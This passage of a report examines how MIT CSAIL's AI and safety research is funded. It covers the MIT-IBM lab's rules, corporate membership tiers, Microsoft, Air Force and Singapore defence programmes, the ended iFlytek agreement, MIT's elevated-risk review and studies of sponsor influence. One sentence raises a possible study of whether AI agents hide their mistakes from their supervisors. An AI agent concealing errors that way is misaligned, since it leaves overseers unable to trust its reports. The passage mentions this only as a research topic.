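They have said that they want AI systems for businesses to work in settings where "reliability, transparency, and trust are essential". This is a goal for their products, and they have not announced a safety programme or set aside a budget for one, but some relevant research is continuing. Hinkel (2026), in *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, listed trustworthy and fair AI among the subjects people from MIT were working on with the new laboratory.

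To get money under the rules of the first application round, a safety group would need a principal investigator from MIT and another from IBM. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026) requires this of every project and allows nobody from outside the two organisations on the team. Awards last one year, with budgets of 150,000 to 300,000, presumably in dollars, which must cover students' pay, part of their tuition and MIT's full overhead charges. Applications closed on June 15, with the first projects due to start on September 1, and the laboratory expects to hold two rounds a year.

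A CSAIL group that wanted to test whether AI agents hide their mistakes from the people supervising them would first have to find an IBM researcher who wanted to lead the project with it, though Ng offers to help with introductions. IBM sells AI agents to businesses, so it has a good reason to want the answer. It has less reason to pay for a study of, for example, how AI companies should share legal responsibility for accidents. The rule on teams would also be awkward for Hadfield-Menell's group, which wrote its 2025 paper on downloadable models with outside collaborators.

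The partners have not published how much IBM will spend, either in the joint announcement or in IBM's own article, so it is unclear whether safety research will gain or lose overall. If the total is about the same as before, giving half of the projects to quantum-related research would leave much less for AI, and safety groups would have to compete for it with people building new models. If IBM has doubled its commitment, the AI half could be as large as the entire old laboratory. The partners also haven't said who will own the results, or whether IBM still has the option to buy out MIT's share.

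## Who pays for CSAIL's research, and what do sponsors get?

CSAIL's research money comes from US government agencies, companies, foreign governments and foundations. The yearly total, which the laboratory calls its research volume, was $72.8 million in fiscal 2019, or about 11% of all research on MIT's campus, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT Reports to the President 2018–2019*. The total rose to $84.5 million in 2020 and was $84.1 million in 2021.

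The small drop in 2021 may only reflect a change in what CSAIL counted. The first two totals included the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body with its US headquarters at the laboratory, but MIT CSAIL's *MIT Reports to the President 2020–2021* doesn't mention it when describing the third. CSAIL had about 619 active research awards that year and at least 124 principal investigators, or roughly five awards and $680,000 per investigator.

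The 2021 report names about a dozen federal sponsors, many of them military, and 46 companies and other outside organisations. The lists give no amounts, so they don't show how much came from government, companies or foundations. They also leave out Microsoft, although the same report describes ten projects in a joint programme with the company. MIT CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's membership programme for companies, says industry funding has grown over the past ten years, but gives no figure.

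### What a company can buy

A company can pay for access to CSAIL's people, for a vote on a pool of small grants, or for a research project of its own. MIT CSAIL Alliances listed these terms in January 2025:

| Arrangement | Yearly price | What the company gets | Say over research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student engagement | $30,000 | Help with recruiting students | None |
| Affiliate | $40,000 | Recruiting help, research briefings and one laboratory visit a year | None |
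| Partner | $90,000 | The same, but with three visits a year, plus custom workshops and the meetings of one research consortium | No vote |
| Consortium member | $180,000 to $250,000, or $450,000 for all three consortia | A seat on the consortium's board | A vote on which projects to fund |
| Sponsored research | Negotiated | A research project | Agrees the scope with the researcher |

The three cheapest options mainly give members help with recruiting and an early look at new research. Members get a book of student résumés and can advertise jobs inside the laboratory. By 2021 more than 100 companies were members, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. For another $90,000 a year, a member can place one of its researchers in a CSAIL group. That probably gives a company more influence than the membership itself, since its employee works beside the group's students every day.

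The consortia, which CSAIL calls initiatives, give companies a formal vote on which projects to support. The board consists of the member companies, CSAIL's director, the professors in charge and an executive director. It writes "problem statements" about things no commercial product can yet do and sends them to the whole laboratory. For example, a bank on the board might want to know when a fraud detector's output is only a guess. Researchers then propose projects, and the board votes to support some of them, usually five to ten a year.

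MIT CSAIL Alliances tells prospective corporate members in its leaflet *ROI of CSAIL Alliances* that they can "influence the direction of a given field" by joining a consortium or sponsoring a project. That is a sales pitch, and the consortia's grants were small. In fiscal 2021, the consortia for machine learning applications, financial technology and learning systems awarded a total of about $2.1 million, or 2.5% of CSAIL's research volume, with an average grant of about $50,000.

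A fourth consortium, the Future of Data, Trust, and Privacy, began in April 2021 with Microsoft, Capital One and two insurers as founding members. It set out to build privacy tools and help shape public policy on data. These companies hold a great deal of personal data and would have to obey any new rules. They know the practical problems well, but they shouldn't be the only ones choosing which policy questions MIT studies.

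Most of the large sums come through sponsored research projects, which usually last at least three years. A project may involve one group, three to five groups with a common theme, or ten or more groups in a "strategic" agreement of five to seven years. The Taiwanese computer maker Quanta agreed to a five-year, $12.5 million collaboration on health care, and the Qatar Computing Research Institute began a $35 million collaboration in 2012.

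A sponsor can't settle the price of a future patent, because US tax rules require MIT to charge a fair market royalty worked out once the patent exists. For inventions made only by MIT's people, the sponsor can choose an exclusive licence with royalties, a free non-exclusive licence, or a licence for its own research. The sponsor's rights to copyrighted material don't cover student theses or journal articles.

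Companies can also pay through the College, which has programmes with Google and Amazon. CSAIL's professors can benefit from such programmes, but the company's agreement is with the College, which also serves many other parts of MIT.

### Who has paid for safety research

Microsoft paid for the programme closest to this subject. The CSAIL-Microsoft Trustworthy and Robust AI Collaboration asked for proposals from teams with researchers from both organisations. Its eight topics included models that resist altered inputs, attacks on machine learning, tools that help people understand a model, and the law and regulation of AI. It had five active projects in 2019 and ten in 2020, as listed in MIT CSAIL's *MIT Reports to the President 2019–2020*:

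- Safe online reinforcement learning in networked systems (Mohammad Alizadeh)
- Machine learning with theoretical guarantees (Tamara Broderick)
- Robust machine learning for high-stakes predictions (John Guttag)
- Explainability and interpretability at scale (Stefanie Jegelka)
- Uncertainty and robustness at scale (Aleksander Madry)
- Robustness and algorithms (Ankur Moitra)
- Verifying and testing neural networks (Martin Rinard)
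- Compression for interpretability (Daniela Rus)
- Distributed, private and efficient machine learning (Vinod Vaikuntanathan)
- Evaluating decisions by risk-aware autonomous systems (Cathy Wu)

Judging by their titles, none of the ten projects was about law or regulation. Perhaps nobody proposed a suitable one, or perhaps the reviewers preferred technical work. The collaboration ended in 2021, as planned.

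The US Air Force has been a larger sponsor. In 2019 it agreed to fund an AI accelerator programme at MIT with $15 million a year for five years. CSAIL's safety groups received only some of this money, because the programme's researchers came from more than 20 parts of MIT's campus and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre.

Madry led one of the accelerator's projects with Antonio Torralba and Arvind Satyanarayan, on explaining machine learning to people who use it to make decisions. He also helped Asu Ozdaglar, now the College's deputy dean, with a project to build tools for developing robust AI. Rus led a third, on autonomous systems that help people make safe decisions. Air Force staff worked inside every team and linked it to the Department of Defense. This is closer contact than a grant usually involves, and it gave the sponsor many chances to explain what it needed.

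MIT CSAIL's sponsor page is poor evidence that the accelerator is still running. It lists the accelerator as a current partnership, but it also lists the collaborations with Microsoft and Qatar, which have ended according to the laboratory's own reports.

Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency started 12 projects at MIT in January 2021. In one of them, Madry's team planned to build SynthBox, a system for testing vision models in computer-generated scenes. The researchers could repaint an object, change the lighting or put something in front of it, and see which change made the model fail. They also wanted to use these scenes to explain a model's decisions, by showing how changing one detail would change its answer.

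Moitra led a more mathematical project on programs that learn by trial and error. For example, a website might learn which articles to recommend from its readers' clicks, when a tenth of those clicks are fake. Existing methods could cope if each fake result was only slightly wrong, or if the program faced very simple choices. Moitra wanted methods that would provably choose almost as well as possible even when an attacker could completely corrupt a fixed share of the results. In another project, Torralba and two colleagues worked on a vision system that would report when a scene didn't fit its assumptions.

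Defence agencies have good reasons to pay for robustness research, because an enemy will try to fool their systems. The results can improve safety for everyone, but they also have military uses. A vision model that still recognises a repainted object is useful both in a self-driving car and in a drone looking for a camouflaged vehicle.

Toyota's research centre at CSAIL, which opened in 2015, paid for work on car safety. Its projects in 2020 included a "safety interlock" for self-driving cars and a car that could explain its own actions.

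Foundations have supported work with less obvious commercial or military value, including research by Dylan Hadfield-Menell's alignment group. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded about $13 million in 2022 for FutureTech's research on trends in AI and their effects. That is about six times what the three CSAIL consortia gave out in fiscal 2021. Foundations can also steer research, since they have their own views about which risks matter, but they have no AI products to protect.

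FutureTech also works directly with AI developers. In September 2026 it published a study with Google on how scientists use AI. Google can offer expertise and data that a university group lacks, but it also sells AI to scientists. An independent group should therefore try to repeat any finding that AI makes scientists more productive.

### The iFlytek agreement

CSAIL's most controversial sponsor in recent years was iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. In June 2018 Rus and the company's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, signed a five-year research agreement. MIT News' announcement, *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek*, did not include a price. The agreement supported three projects. James Glass worked on speech systems that learn without labelled examples, Randall Davis on detecting cognitive decline, and Joshua Tenenbaum on more human-like AI.

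Eight months before the signing, Human Rights Watch reported in *China Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017) that iFlytek was helping Chinese authorities develop a system to pick out targeted voices in phone calls. In *Risky partner*, Harney (2019) then identified a 2016 notice naming an iFlytek subsidiary as the supplier of 25 voice-collection systems to police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang. China was holding Uighurs and members of other Muslim minorities in camps in the region. Harney found no evidence that MIT's research was meant for use there.

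CSAIL told Harney that it had considered the concerns and decided to continue, because the researchers could publish all their results and didn't expect immediate applications. Davis and Glass said that iFlytek hadn't interfered. Davis added that the company had sent nobody to his lab and had no exclusive access to his results.

These are good answers to the worry that a sponsor might control the research, but weaker ones to the worry about surveillance. A published speech-recognition method is available to everyone, including the company that sells voice systems to the police. The agreement also let iFlytek present itself as a partner of one of the world's best-known AI laboratories.

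MIT had begun to tighten its rules two months before Harney's story. The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019) reported that projects tied to China, Russia or Saudi Arabia would face extra checks, and that MIT had cut ties with the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on a trade blacklist for its part in abuses in Xinjiang. MIT ended its agreement with iFlytek in February 2020 after a review under the tighter rules, according to The Washington Times (2020), citing Wired. Some students and staff had opposed the relationship.

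It is unclear whether the review or the blacklist mattered more. CSAIL was still defending the agreement in June 2019, after the new checks had begun, and MIT ended it only after the US government had acted. The review may have been slow, but the order of events doesn't suggest that MIT would have made the same decision as quickly on its own.

MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process* sets out how the checks work now:

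1. A committee of professional staff investigates the sponsor and suggests changes to the project. It can recommend approval or refer a project with serious remaining risks to a senior group.
2. A committee led by faculty reviews a small number of projects to judge whether they serve MIT's academic mission.
3. The Senior Risk Group, made up of the vice provost for international activities, the vice president for research and the general counsel, approves the projects referred to it with a plan for managing the risks, or stops them.

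The reviewers consider national security, economic competition and human rights, including whether a project would "indirectly legitimize" abuses. CSAIL's 2019 defence of the iFlytek agreement didn't address that last question. The checks have some effect. In the McGovern Institute's *MIT response to Wall Street Journal opinion essay* (2021), MIT said it had turned down some projects with Chinese partners or funding and modified others.

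The reviewers also ask whether a sponsor would have "undue external influence over the direction of MIT research or education". That question should be asked about any large sponsor, but the review process applies mainly to three countries. MIT may also use it for other foreign projects that look risky, such as those with defence agencies, and a new agreement with Singapore's defence agency could be among them. A research contract with an American AI company wouldn't normally go through this process.

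### Less federal money

Federal awards to MIT fell in 2025 and 2026, and the university has been seeking more research money from companies. However, The Tech's *The Institute’s net assets reach an all-time high despite federal government pressures* (2025) reported that MIT as a whole had an operating surplus of $425.9 million for fiscal 2025 and an endowment of $27.4 billion, up 11.4% in a year.

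Donors have restricted much of MIT's endowment to particular purposes, and CSAIL's principal investigators have to raise most of their own research money. An investigator who loses a National Science Foundation grant may need a new sponsor within months to keep paying students. A company that offers funding can then ask for more, such as a topic closer to its products, and the investigator is less able to refuse.

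### Do sponsors shape the research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known study of this question that includes MIT. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier efforts to influence science. The researchers searched public records, such as professors' CVs, for ties between large technology companies and computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from these companies.

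The result shows that such funding was common, but the study didn't test whether taking a company's money changed what a professor chose to study or concluded. Many professors don't publish a full list of their sponsors, and those who do may not be typical. The study also counted small awards and large contracts alike as ties.

*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a later study by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, examined about 78,000 papers in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Company presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. This is better evidence of a trend because it covers a whole field over time. But the study can't show who influenced whom, since company researchers and academics may write papers together because they already care about the same problem.

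Defenders of corporate funding can argue that CSAIL investigators are protected because they have several sponsors and can publish what they find. In early 2021, for example, Madry had robustness projects with Microsoft, the Air Force and Singapore's defence agency, so none of the three could have ended his research by withdrawing.

But all three of Madry's sponsors wanted AI systems that would work reliably. Although having several sponsors makes a researcher less dependent on any one of them, neither that nor the right to publish helps much with a subject that none of them wants to fund. A study of whether AI companies should need a licence, for example, might interest neither Microsoft nor the Air Force.

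Sponsors might also discourage researchers from speaking out. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, reported that between 2020 and 2025 CSAIL made no public statement on China's abuses of AI, while MIT continued to collaborate with Chinese institutions. This is weak evidence of influence, because the group found that only two of about 30 centres had condemned the abuses, and a computing laboratory may see no reason to issue statements about governments.

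The evidence that sponsors influence the choice of topics in CSAIL's safety research is much stronger than the evidence that they interfere with results. Consortium members vote on projects, and Microsoft's programme set its topics in advance. The two researchers who spoke publicly about iFlytek, the sponsor with the worst reputation, both said it had not interfered with their work.
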